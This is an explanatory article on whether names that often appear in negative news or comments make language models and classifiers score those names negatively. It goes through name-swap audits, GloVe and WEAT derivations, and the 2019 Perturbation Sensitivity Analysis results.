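# How negative contexts in training text can make a language model score a name as negative

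## The claim and the steps it depends on

Software that rates text for tone or abuse can give two sentences different scores when they differ only in a person's name. One proposed cause is that some names appear in the training text mostly in reports of crimes, scandals and quarrels. A model that learns about words from the words around them may then score the names themselves as negative.

In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) give the usual example. They used a model that rates how abusive a text is, from 0 to 1, to score short sentences that differed only in the pop singer they named. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90, while the same sentence scored 0.80 with Katy Perry, 0.74 with Taylor Swift and 0.69 with Rihanna.

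Their explanation starts from the general point that the contexts in which a word appears shape what a model learns about it, and this includes names. If a name is "often mentioned in negative linguistic contexts", they wrote, a trained model "might inadvertently associate negativity to that name", and would then misjudge other sentences that contain it.

A second model, which rates sentiment from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), ranked the same four sentences differently. Rihanna had the lowest abuse score but the most negative sentiment score, at −0.60, while Katy Perry had the second-highest abuse score but the least negative sentiment score, at −0.10. If each name were negative to a fixed degree, both models should rank the names in roughly the same order. Negative contexts in training text could still explain the scores, because the two models may have learned from different text, but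 the explanation has to be about how a particular model treats a name, not about the singer's general reputation.

### Training and scores

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model, in the strict sense, as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, developers run the model over billions of words, mostly from the web, and have it predict each word in turn. After a wrong prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the right word becomes more likely next time. In the process the model learns, without being given definitions, a word vector for everything in its vocabulary, which is a list of numbers that represents the word. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model repeatedly trained on sentences like "The professor said that he" may learn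 to associate professors with male pronouns. The claim about names is that a model repeatedly trained on text that mentions a name alongside a crime may likewise learn to associate the name with the crime.

Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller, chosen dataset. One of the textbook's examples pairs the sentence "The show was a big disappointment" with the answer "Negative", and enough such pairs teach a general word predictor to rate sentiment. A name could also gain a negative association at this stage. Suppose people have labelled a large set of comments as abusive or harmless, and one politician's name is common in the abusive ones and rare in the rest. The name then helps to predict the label, so the model will learn to use it. "Training text" in the claim can therefore mean either news and web pages or labelled comments, and anyone trying to fix the problem needs to know which.

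Developers have seen the labelled-comment version of this effect with words for social groups. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, told Tech Brew (2023) that online abuse targets certain identities so often that a model may treat words like "gay" or "Muslim" as toxic in themselves. Her team responded by adding harmless sentences containing those words to the training data. This is a developer's account rather than an experiment, but the choice of remedy is some evidence that the surrounding text caused the problem.

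A sentiment score measures how positive or negative a text is, while a toxicity score measures how abusive it is, so a sad obituary should have a negative sentiment score and a low toxicity score. Perspective API is Jigsaw's widely used service for scoring toxicity. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it will probably make someone leave the conversation. Publishers use the scores to warn commenters, help moderators and let readers filter what they see. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Prabhakaran and colleagues did not name the toxicity model they used.

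### What a name swap can show

The comparison of Timberlake with Rihanna is a name swap. Researchers replace one name in a sentence with another, keep the rest the same, and attribute any change in the score to the name. The method predates its use on software. In a 2004 field experiment that Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) describe as a classic in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers comparable job applications under different names. Applicants with White-associated names received roughly 50% more callbacks than those with Black-associated names. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) applied the method to software in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They wrote 8,640 test sentences and ran them through 219 systems, more than 75% of which tended to give higher emotional intensity scores to sentences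 about one gender or race. The 2019 study compared individual famous people instead of groups.

Swapping one name for another establishes that the model reacts to the name, but why it reacts is much harder to determine, because no two names differ only in reputation. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Nayeem and Rafiei note that a model may keep "Emily" as one token but split "Emilee" into two. They checked nearly half a million first names against 12 vocabularies and found only 4,052 that were single tokens in all of them. Two names that look well matched to a person may therefore be quite different inputs to a model.

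In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, Kong (2026) tested how name swaps and other small edits changed the scores of a search model that ranks professional profiles. Name swaps moved the score by 11.4% of its size on average. Substituting invented strings, which have no history of bad press, moved it by 13.7%. Both percentages are rough, since the comparison uses only five pairs of each kind, imperfectly matched. Still, the score can evidently change by a sizeable amount without any negative context.

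A name can also suggest several social traits at once, so swapping one name for another can change more than one of them. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, asked several models what its names suggested and found that perceived social class tended to follow perceived race; one model labelled 93% of the Black-coded names as lower status. "Justin Timberlake" and "Rihanna" likewise differ in gender, race and number of words, as well as in what newspapers have printed about them, and any of these differences might account for some of the gap between 0.90 and 0.69.

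### The four steps

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. The name occurs often in negative contexts in the text used for training.
2. The model's representation of the name absorbs that negativity.
3. The model's output changes when the name goes into an otherwise identical sentence.
4. Someone is worse off as a result.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. To test whether a name appears in negative contexts, researchers can count how often negative words occur near it in the training text and compare the result with other names. This requires access to the text, which outsiders often lack. For instance, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put politicians' names into identical sentences and found that the models' answers varied with the name. They suggested that the training data may be the cause,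 but they did not have access to the training corpora.

The usual evidence about how a model represents names is an association test, which measures whether the model ties some names more closely than others to unpleasant words. For example, *RPAM* (2026), which proposes a new measure of this kind, contrasts names such as Brad and Emily with names such as Darnell and Aisha, and words such as "love" and "sunrise" with words such as "murder" and "jail". A test like this can detect negativity in the model but not identify its source.

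Name swaps directly test whether changing the name changes the model's output. But the output can change even when the earlier steps are false, for the reasons just given, so a change is weak evidence about the training text. The most direct way to test whether the training text affects the scores is to alter the text, retrain the model, and see whether the scores change.

Whether a negative score harms anyone is a separate question, and the person harmed may not be the one named. A website that removed comments scoring above 0.75 on toxicity would delete "I hate Justin Timberlake" and "I hate Katy Perry" but leave up the same remark about Taylor Swift or Rihanna. The filter would give Timberlake and Perry more protection from abuse, and it would harm people whose harmless comments about them were removed. If a system screened job applicants by sentiment, the applicant would be the one harmed.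 Evidence about harm has to come from such decisions, because an association inside a model may never affect them.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested that last gap on eight current models, using Chilean surnames that suggest high or ordinary social standing. When forced to divide 100 points between levels of status, seven of the eight models gave clearly more high-status points to the elite surnames, in one case 62 more. The models then assessed applicants whose records were identical except for the surname. The difference between elite and common surnames was negligible in five models, by a standard fixed in advance, and small at most in the other three. Models with stronger associations did not reliably show larger effects on decisions (correlation 0.20, p = 0.63). However, eight models are too few to estimate that correlation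 precisely, and the experiment concerned status, not crime or scandal. *RPAM*, by contrast, reports that its association measure predicts model outputs well. Both findings can be right, since what a model writes and whom it selects are different outcomes, but together they make it unsafe to infer harm from an association score.

Of the four links, Prabhakaran and colleagues tested only the change in output, by inserting names into online comments. They also estimated how many labels this change could flip, which is relevant to harm, but they did not observe any harm. They suggested negative contexts as a plausible cause, but did not examine either model's training text or internal representations. A footnote says that the influence of contexts like these often operates through word vectors.

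Later papers have sometimes credited the study with more. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, cite it as having shown that representations of named entities incorporate sentiment, and *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023) cites it as evidence about pretrained language models. The 2019 paper refers only to "a trained model" and describes its two systems as neural networks that did well on standard tests. It does not specify whether either was pretrained.

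### Bad news, blame and the person behind the name

"Negative context" is a loose phrase because it covers different relations between a name and the negative words near it. In an invented news story by Helen Croft, a newspaper's court reporter, a judge has jailed Alan Marsh for eleven years for stabbing Peter Lowe outside a pub. Words like "stabbing" and "jailed" appear close to all three names. For Marsh, the article contains both a terrible event and an adverse judgement, since it presents him as the person responsible. For Lowe, it contains the event but no judgement against him, and Croft only reported it.

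Counting the negative words near each name would barely distinguish the three people. Over a year, the count might well be highest for Croft, because her name would appear on a couple of hundred such stories and the other two names in a handful. Taken literally, the 2019 explanation covers all three people, because it depends only on what sort of text surrounds the name.

Balahur, Steinberger and colleagues (2013), who built software to track opinion in the news, observed in *Sentiment Analysis in the News* that such systems usually gave people negative values when they appeared in bad news, such as coverage of the 2008 financial crisis. This happened mostly regardless of their role, even when they were trying to help. The team also asked people to label the sentiment in 1,592 quotations, and pairs of labellers agreed less than half the time. Agreement rose to 60% when the team told labellers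 to mark only the sentiment toward the person discussed and ignore whether the news was good or bad. It reached 81% after the team added rules against interpreting the text or using background knowledge.

Those labellers were trying to measure what is now called target-oriented sentiment, which is what a sentence expresses toward one named person in it, as distinct from its overall tone. *Towards Target-dependent Sentiment Classification in News Articles* (2021) found that news conveys this sentiment largely by describing what the person did. In the invented story, the deciding fact is that Marsh does the stabbing. A model that tracks who did what could learn something bad about Marsh and nothing bad about Lowe or Croft, but a model that goes by how near each name is to negative words could not. The phrase "negative contexts" doesn't specify which of the two a trained language model resembles.

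Even in Marsh's case, the man is distinct from his name. He stabbed someone, and a model that can report that fact is working properly. The model goes wrong if the name "Alan Marsh" makes it treat a sentence about a different Alan Marsh, who wants to rent a flat, as more negative. Shwartz and colleagues raised this concern about first names. Some of the models they tested tended to continue "Donald" on its own with "Trump", reading a common name as a reference to one famous man (an effect called grounding). They imagined a screening system that rejects a job applicant named Donald for that reason.

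Sometimes, though, a writer uses a name to bring the person to mind. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the pair "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", which should get very different sentiment scores. They accept that their method would count that difference as name sensitivity, but argue that trends across a large and varied set of sentences still point to bias in the model. That seems reasonable for sentences like "I hate Rihanna", where the sentiment doesn't depend on who she is. But a model with no name sensitivity at all would fail to capture part of what people say when they make comparisons like the first two.

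## Why learning from context could make a name negative

Someone who reads "the vet weighed the quorrel" and "the quorrel slept in its basket" can guess without a definition that a quorrel is a pet. Linguists call the general idea that the words that tend to surround a word carry much of its meaning the distributional hypothesis. This is why a computer can learn useful things about words from text alone. Learning from context works well for ordinary words such as "fraud", because what people write around the word depends largely on what it means.

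The text around a name such as "Alan Marsh" depends on what has happened to men called Alan Marsh and on which of those events people chose to report. Training still treats names like any other words.

### The effect in GloVe

GloVe, a method for making word vectors that Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues published in 2014, is simple enough for us to derive the effect on paper. As Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, describe it, a program first goes through the text and fills in a table of counts. It then searches for numbers that satisfy this equation as nearly as possible for every pair of words i and j:

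w_i·u_j + b_i + c_j = log X_ij

- X_ij is the number of times word j occurs near word i, for instance within ten words of it. (GloVe actually uses a weighted count, which makes no difference here.)
- w_i is the word vector of word i.
- u_j is a second vector for word j, which represents it as a neighbour of other words.
- w_i·u_j is the dot product of the two vectors: multiply the first number in one by the first number in the other, do the same for the second numbers and so on, and add up the results.
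- b_i and c_j are single numbers, one for each word, which allow for the fact that some words are common everywhere.
- log is the natural logarithm.

Now take two names. Name A occurs near "fraud" 80 times and near "award" 20 times, and name B has the reverse. Suppose that the fit is exact. For name A,

w_A·u_fraud + b_A + c_fraud = log 80

w_A·u_award + b_A + c_award = log 20

Subtract the second line from the first. The term b_A appears in both, so it cancels:

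w_A·(u_fraud − u_award) + (c_fraud − c_award) = log(80/20) ≈ 1.39

The same steps for name B give

w_B·(u_fraud − u_award) + (c_fraud − c_award) = log(20/80) ≈ −1.39

Subtract B's line from A's. The two c terms belong to "fraud" and "award" rather than to either name, so they cancel too:

(w_A − w_B)·(u_fraud − u_award) = log(80/20) − log(20/80) ≈ 2.77

The vector u_fraud − u_award points from "award" toward "fraud", and A's vector lies further along it than B's. The 2.77 is the distance between them in that direction, multiplied by the length of u_fraud − u_award. This result compares two names. For one name alone, the c terms do not cancel, so its position depends partly on how common "fraud" and "award" are in general. The equations also give no natural zero point at which a name is neutral.

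Next, suppose that A becomes ten times as famous with the same mix of coverage, so all of A's counts increase tenfold, including "fraud" to 800 and "award" to 200. Every logarithm in A's equations rises by log 10, or about 2.30, and b_A can rise by the same amount, so no other term has to change. The difference between the names is still 2.77. Under an exact fit, then, a celebrity's name with thousands of bad stories is no more negative than an obscure person's name with a handful, if the proportions are equal.

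Software that uses GloVe vectors usually uses the w vectors, but the direction above comes from the u vectors. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) connects the two using an earlier proof that, under an exact fit and some assumptions about geometry, each word's u vector is its w vector multiplied by a constant. The names therefore also differ along w_fraud − w_award, by a rescaled amount.

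The result also holds for word2vec, the other well-known method of the period besides GloVe. Ethayarajh and colleagues recount a proof by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg that word2vec, in its usual form, implicitly fits a logarithm minus a constant. The logarithm is of how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. The same two subtractions remove the frequencies and the constant, leaving 2.77.

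### Why real training departs from the exact fit

GloVe minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors, with one error for each pair of words. With the usual settings, the weight is (X_ij/100)^0.75 for counts below 100 and 1 for higher counts. An error on A's 80 occurrences near "fraud" therefore has a weight of about 0.85, against 0.30 for an error on the 20 near "award". After the tenfold increase, both weights are 1, so errors of the same size add more to the total and training tends to match A's counts more closely. Fame can therefore matter in practice, even though it drops out of the derivation. If a name never appears near "award", that pair has a weight of zero and no direct influence on the name's vector, so the name's position relative to "award" depends on the other words around it.

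The vectors are also far too short for an exact fit. A widely used set of GloVe vectors has 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million distinct tokens. By my arithmetic, training adjusts about 1.3 billion numbers to fit a table with nearly five trillion cells, although most of the cells are empty. The procedure therefore has to find patterns that many words share. "Fraud", "indictment" and "prosecutors" appear near similar words and so get similar vectors. A name could therefore move toward "fraud" without ever having appeared near it.

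It is hard to predict whether this compression weakens or strengthens an association. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the gender associations of word2vec vectors with those in the training text. On average, training did not make most words more gendered than they were in the text, but it exaggerated the association for stereotyped words such as "nurse". They did not run the comparison for names and crime.

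Shared patterns can also make an association hard to remove. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) that the vectors for the twelve months form a circle, and that they still do after every sentence in which two months occur together is removed. Their explanation is that the time of year affects how often many other words appear, so the remaining text still contains the pattern. A scandal probably affects a person's coverage in a similar way. If so, deleting the sentences that put a name near "fraud" would leave many others about lawyers, hearings and resignations.

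Rare names bring a different problem, because their counts are so small that much of what their vectors encode is due to chance. A name with four occurrences near "fraud" and one near "award" has the same ratio as A, so an exact fit would give it the same value, 1.39. One more story about an award would cut that value to 0.69, but would cut A's only to 1.34.

The derivation is therefore an argument that negative contexts *can* make a name negative. It can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a real model, because the 2.77 comes from invented counts and from a perfect fit that real training never reaches.

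### From a word vector to a sentiment score

A difference between two vectors matters only if some later step turns it into a difference in scores. ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a programming tutorial from 2017, shows how easily this happens. It takes ready-made GloVe vectors and a standard list of positive and negative words, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. In effect, the classifier finds a direction from negative words to positive ones and scores any other word by its position along it. It correctly classified about 95% of the words held back for testing. A sentence's score is the average of its words' scores.

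"My name is Emily" scored 2.23, "My name is Heather" 1.40, "My name is Yvette" 0.98 and "My name is Shaniqua" −0.47. The classifier was trained on single opinion words, not sentences about people, so the differences must come from the names' vectors. Three of the four words in each sentence are the same, so the gap of 2.70 between the Emily and Shaniqua sentences means a gap of about 10.8 between the names themselves, roughly the same as between "world-famous" (6.9) and "fragile" (−4.0).

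The tutorial then scored 153 first names from four ethnic groups. The average score differed between groups by much more than chance would explain, but group membership accounted for only about 21% of the variation. The rest was between names in the same group. This suggests that a name's score depends on much besides ethnicity, possibly including the contexts in which that name appeared in the training text. The tutorial did not examine the training text, so it doesn't show how much those contexts contributed.

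### The Word Embedding Association Test

Two of the tutorial's four lists of names came from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), which had appeared a few months earlier. The paper introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT ("word embedding" is another term for a word vector). WEAT is modelled on a psychological experiment that times how quickly people pair, say, flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Instead of reaction times, it uses the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

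Let P be a set of pleasant words and Q a set of unpleasant ones. The association of a name w is

s(w) = (mean of cos(w, p) over all p in P) − (mean of cos(w, q) over all q in Q)

A positive value means that the name is closer, on average, to the pleasant words. For two equally large sets of names, S and T, the effect size is

d = (mean of s over S − mean of s over T) / (standard deviation of s over S and T together)

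and its largest possible value is 2.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They used 32 European American names, 32 African American names, 25 pleasant words and 25 unpleasant words, and found that the European American names were closer to the pleasant words (d = 1.41). They also tested names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's job-application experiment, and found d = 1.50 with the same words and d = 1.28 with a shorter word list. They had to drop some names from both sets because they were too rare in the text.

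*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, includes the full word lists. The unpleasant words include "murder", "assault", "jail", "kill", "vomit" and "cancer". We would therefore expect this result if African American names appeared more often on the web in reports of crime, in hostile comments, or in writing about poverty, which is also on the list. The team used pre-trained word vectors and did not count the words around each name, so the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

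The d of 1.41 measures how cleanly the two groups separate, not how negative the names were, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. Groups can separate cleanly even when their scores are close together. Ethayarajh and colleagues take the extreme case of one target word and one attribute word on each side, where d is always 2 or −2, however small the underlying difference. They could make "door" score as either more male or more female than "curtain" by choosing the attribute words. Word frequency can also distort the test.

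Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, repeated the names test with much longer lists of emotional words and with GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire. The European American names again had the more positive association, but both groups of names were closer to the positive words than to the negative ones. "More negative than other names" is therefore a safer description of the 2017 finding than "negative". This fits the derivation, where only the comparison between names had a definite value.

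Neither study looked specifically for associations with crime. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) didn't either, but it found some by using an algorithm to sort first names into groups and find the words that set each group apart. In word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News, the words for one group of names included "aggravated robbery", "aggravated assault" and "felonious assault". These are among the examples that raters judged most offensive, so they are not typical of the output. Still, they concern crimes and come from news text, and the claim about names depends on both.

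None of this work tests the claim about one person. Thousands of people share a first name, and its vector mixes the contexts of all of them with those of any other use of the word. Swinger and colleagues had to discard names such as "May" and "Virginia" because they have other meanings. "Justin Timberlake" would normally be two words, and every Justin in the text would affect the vector for "Justin".

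### Models that predict the next word

GloVe gives a word the same vector wherever it appears. A current language model starts with a fixed vector for each token, then recalculates it at each layer using the preceding text. The name "Marsh" therefore gets one vector after "the convicted fraudster" and a different one after "the prizewinning novelist".

The subtraction still works. Let h be the model's vector for the text so far. In the simplest version, the model gives each possible next word j a probability proportional to e^(h·u_j), so the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "fraud" and "award" is h·(u_fraud − u_award). Suppose two openings are identical except for the name. If the training text continues A's opening with "fraud" four times as often as with "award", and does the reverse for B's, an exact fit again makes h·(u_fraud − u_award) 2.77 higher for A's opening than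 for B's.

Now h belongs to the whole opening rather than to the name. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) connects next-word training to a table of counts with a row for each opening instead of each word. This table is even emptier than GloVe's, because most long openings occur once or never. A model's response to a new sentence about A therefore depends on how it generalises from other sentences, which the derivation cannot predict.

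Some evidence suggests that simple counts still matter in large models. Karkada and colleagues used only pairwise counts to derive the shapes that months and years should form, and found close matches inside a large language model. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) studied attention, the mechanism by which a model passes information from one word to another. They replaced it with its average over a large body of text, so that it no longer responded to the particular sentence. Early in training, this made almost no difference to how well three models of very different sizes predicted text. It made more difference later, as the models came to rely more on context. The averaged attention was also a better guide to a word's average representation than counts of words occurring together.

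Adler and colleagues conclude that a representation has two parts, an average over the training text and a contribution from the current context. If that is right, any negativity a name picked up from old news stories would probably be mostly in the average, and the rest of the sentence could add to it or outweigh it. A sentence like "I hate Rihanna" has very little context to do either, though "hate" is already negative.

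The clearest difference from GloVe is that a model that processes a sentence in order can, in principle, distinguish who did what. GloVe uses counts, so it can barely distinguish the investigator from the culprit in "A exposed the fraud that B committed", for the same reason that it could barely distinguish Alan Marsh from the man he stabbed. A model that processes the words in order may separate them because "exposed the fraud" and "committed the fraud" can lead to different vectors and different predictions about what comes next.

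Models may not reliably keep track of who did what to whom. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave four models sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". People rated this as more similar to "the author was saved by the lawyer" than to "the author saved the lawyer", but in all four models, reversing the roles changed the internal representations less than rewording the sentence did. A second experiment, with 1,200 sentences, found little information about roles in the models' main representations, though some of the attention components in one model, BERT, captured it well. So the information was available but only weakly influenced the overall representation. The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters and none was trained beyond word prediction, so the result may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

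A model that can represent the facts may still learn a cruder association between words. Zhang (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found that models fine-tuned on a small amount of text tended to learn which words occur together instead of the facts the text stated. The investigator's name could therefore become linked to "fraud" even though every article praised her. But Zhang also found that these associations did not transfer well to tasks that needed reasoning, so a model might write "fraud" after her name too often without treating her as a fraudster when asked to assess her.

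Context also complicates the measurement, because WEAT needs one vector per word and these models produce a different one for each sentence. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) instead puts the test words into short templates such as "T is A", where T is a target and A an attribute, and uses the probabilities the model assigns. The result depends on the template as well as the name, so a tester needs many different sentences before attributing a result to the name itself.

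## Swapping names in comments: the 2019 test

The sentences about pop singers were only an illustration. For their main test, Prabhakaran and colleagues took online comments, swapped different names into the same place in each one, and recorded how the score changed. They call this Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis. It needs no human labels because it checks only whether the score changes with the name, not whether the score is right.

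The comments came from Facebook replies to politicians, Facebook replies to other public figures, Reddit, and the forums of Fitocracy, a fitness site. From each of these four sources, the team randomly drew 1,000 comments that had at most 50 words and contained a pronoun such as "he" or "her". The team then replaced the pronoun with each name in turn, so that every name appeared in every comment. In an invented example, "She should be ashamed of herself" would become "Rihanna should be ashamed of herself".

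The team searched for comments containing pronouns, which can refer to anyone. Searching for names would have made the sample depend on the names chosen, since people who mention Rihanna, for example, are often writing about music. Because there are only a few pronouns, the method is also easy to use in many other languages, though the team mentions Japanese and Malay as exceptions. They balanced female and male pronouns in the sample.

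The researchers used the names of controversial people, chosen by how often Wikipedia users edit their pages. They expected these names to have stronger associations and so make a good demonstration. They had no comparison list of uncontroversial people, so the results can't show whether controversy matters, and may overstate how much the models react to ordinary names. The researchers also hid the names in their chart because they considered them sensitive, so readers can't check what newspapers had printed about the people with the worst scores.

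### The four measures

Let f(x) be the model's score for comment x with its original pronoun, and f(x_n) its score after name n has replaced the pronoun. The paper defines four measures:

- **ScoreSens** is the average of f(x_n) − f(x) over all comments, for one name. It gives the direction and size of the name's usual effect.
- **ScoreDev** is the standard deviation of f(x_n) across the names, calculated for each comment and then averaged over the comments.
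- **ScoreRange** is the highest f(x_n) minus the lowest, again calculated for each comment and then averaged.
- **LabelDist** concerns labels instead of scores. Choose a threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. For one name, take the comments that are toxic with the pronoun and those that are toxic with the name, and calculate 1 − (number in both sets)/(number in either set). Then average over the names.

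The four "I hate ..." sentences show how the range and standard deviation are calculated. Their toxicity scores were 0.90, 0.80, 0.74 and 0.69, a range of 0.21. The mean is 0.7825, and the scores differ from it by 0.1175, 0.0175, −0.0425 and −0.0925. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared difference, is 0.078. The sentiment scores, in the same order, were −0.30, −0.10, −0.40 and −0.60, with a range of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.18.

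The sentiment figures are more than twice as large, but the sentiment scale, which runs from −1 to +1, is also twice as long. As shares of their scales, the two ranges are similar, at 25% for sentiment and 21% for the other model. But the two models rank the singers differently, so models can be about equally sensitive to names overall and still score particular names differently.

LabelDist is the easiest of the four to misread. Suppose the model labels 100 of 1,000 comments toxic with their original pronouns. When a name replaces the pronouns, the model still labels 95 of those comments toxic, along with 10 others. Then 95 comments are in both sets and 110 are in at least one, so the distance is 1 − 95/110, or about 0.14, even though the name changed the labels of only 15 of the 1,000 comments.

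### What happened to the scores

| Comments | Toxicity ScoreRange | Sentiment ScoreRange | Toxicity ScoreDev | Sentiment ScoreDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, politicians | 0.107 | 0.360 | 0.022 | 0.070 |
| Facebook, public figures | 0.118 | 0.420 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| Reddit | 0.107 | 0.376 | 0.022 | 0.072 |
| Fitocracy | 0.103 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.071 |

In the average comment, the toxicity score was a little over 0.10 higher with one name than with another. That is enough for a site to hide a comment about one person and show the same comment about someone else. The sentiment gap of roughly 0.4 is enough to move a comment from mildly negative (−0.2) to mildly positive (+0.2).

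Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that the sentiment model is much more sensitive to names than the toxicity model. Its raw ScoreRange is more than three times as large, but some of that difference comes from the sentiment scale being longer. ScoreRange covers 18–21% of the sentiment scale and 10–12% of the toxicity scale, so by this measure the sentiment model is less than twice as sensitive.

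ScoreRange also depends on how many names the team tried, because a longer list is more likely to include an extreme one. If the scores for different names follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 1.1 standard deviations for two names, 3.1 for ten and 5.0 for a hundred. The toxicity model's standard deviation is 0.022, so those ranges would be about 0.025, 0.07 and 0.11. The text of the paper doesn't give the number of names, so other researchers can't easily compare their own ranges with these. ScoreDev doesn't have this problem, and it implies smaller differences, with two names picked at random usually producing toxicity scores only 0.02 or 0.03 apart.

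ScoreSens measures each name's average effect on the score. With the toxicity model and the Reddit comments, some names raised the score by more than 0.03 and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Politicians and actors tended to have higher ScoreSens values than musicians and athletes. This may be because the model learned from comments in which people often abuse politicians.

The highest and lowest of these averages differ by roughly 0.05, only about half of the ScoreRange for Reddit. If each name had a fixed amount of negativity, the same two names would give the highest and lowest scores in every comment, and the two figures would be equal. Different names must therefore have given the extreme scores in different comments. A politician's name might matter more in a comment about voting than in one about a film, or the model might simply be erratic. Either way, the average negative effect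 predicted by the claim about negative contexts is only part of how a name affects a score.

Another weakness of ScoreSens and LabelDist is that they compare names with pronouns. A full name is longer than "she", refers to a public figure, and may have been rare in the training data. It can also clash with the rest of the comment, as in "Justin Timberlake should be ashamed of herself". Suppose that any full name raises the toxicity score by 0.01. Every name's ScoreSens is then 0.01 too high, but the difference between two names stays the same. The 0.05 gap between names is therefore better evidence of name sensitivity than the 0.03 rise for any one name. That gap could still partly reflect differences in length, gender or familiarity rather than reputation.

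LabelDist for the toxicity model was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. The 2019 paper interprets this as meaning that roughly 10–40% of the comments labelled toxic, not of all comments, could change label. The values were high even at high thresholds, where few comments may count as toxic and a couple of changes can make a large difference. If five comments are above the threshold with their pronouns and only three of them with a name, LabelDist is 0.40. In *Automated Ableism* (Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023), a later study of words for disabilities, clinical terms raised one toxicity model's scores by only 0.01 on average, yet LabelDist was 0.93.

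Swapping names tended to change the toxicity score more in comments that contained little else to suggest abuse. The size of the average change, ignoring its direction, had a moderate correlation of −0.48 with the comment's original score, which accounts for about 23% of the variation in the size of the change. Part of this may come from the scale, since a comment already at 0.97 has almost no room to rise. For a moderator, the larger changes in mild comments are often harmless because the score stays far below the threshold.

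### Should a score ignore the name?

The method assumes that a good model would give a comment the same score whatever name it contains. This isn't always true, since "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different scores. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore rely on trends across many varied comments to reveal bias.

Some of a name's ScoreSens could come from the model correctly scoring comments whose meaning the name has changed. Averaging helps when these changes go in opposite directions. "I'm glad he won" becomes worse if "he" is Hitler, and "I'm glad he lost" arguably becomes better. But "We need more people like him", "He was right" and "I miss him" all become worse, so averaging over them would not remove the effect. How much cancels depends on the comments in the sample. The team also chose controversial people, whose names are most likely to change a comment's meaning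 in this way.

The Fitocracy results are some evidence that this isn't the main explanation. Most remarks about a third person on a fitness forum probably don't depend on who the person is. A sentence such as "I told her to try lighter weights" should get the same score for anyone. Yet the scores varied about as much there as in replies to politicians, where a person's identity should matter more often. The claim about fitness remarks is an assumption, though, because nobody has published a count of how many of the 4,000 comments would change meaning with the name.

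The assumption is also easier to accept for toxicity than for sentiment. A remark's wording usually determines whether it is abusive, even if the target is unpopular, but whether it is positive may depend on whom it praises. The Hitler comparison is an exception for toxicity, because it is an insult and the Gandhi comparison is not.

The assumption also matters when correcting the scores. For people who can't retrain a model, the authors suggest scoring a comment with many different names and using the average. Averaging would give the four singers the same score, but it would also remove the difference between the Hitler and Gandhi comparisons. A moderation service might accept that loss, but someone studying what people say about politicians probably shouldn't.

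### Real comments and fixed sentences

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by writing the sentences themselves. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad used eleven templates, each with a slot for a person. Seven also have a slot for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking", and four are neutral, such as "I saw Amanda in the market". They filled the person slot with one of 40 first names, half associated with African Americans and half with European Americans, or one of 20 phrases such as "my son" and "my daughter". The templates produced 8,640 sentences, which make up the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Researchers still often use it to test sentiment and toxicity classifiers, according to the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025).

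The 219 systems were entries in a 2018 contest to rate the emotion in tweets. Contestants had to run their systems on the sentences without knowing what the sentences were for. Of the 36 entries that rated how positive a text was, 29 gave consistently higher scores to sentences with European American names, 4 did the reverse, and 3 showed no significant difference. For anger, fear and sadness, most entries gave higher scores to sentences with African American names.

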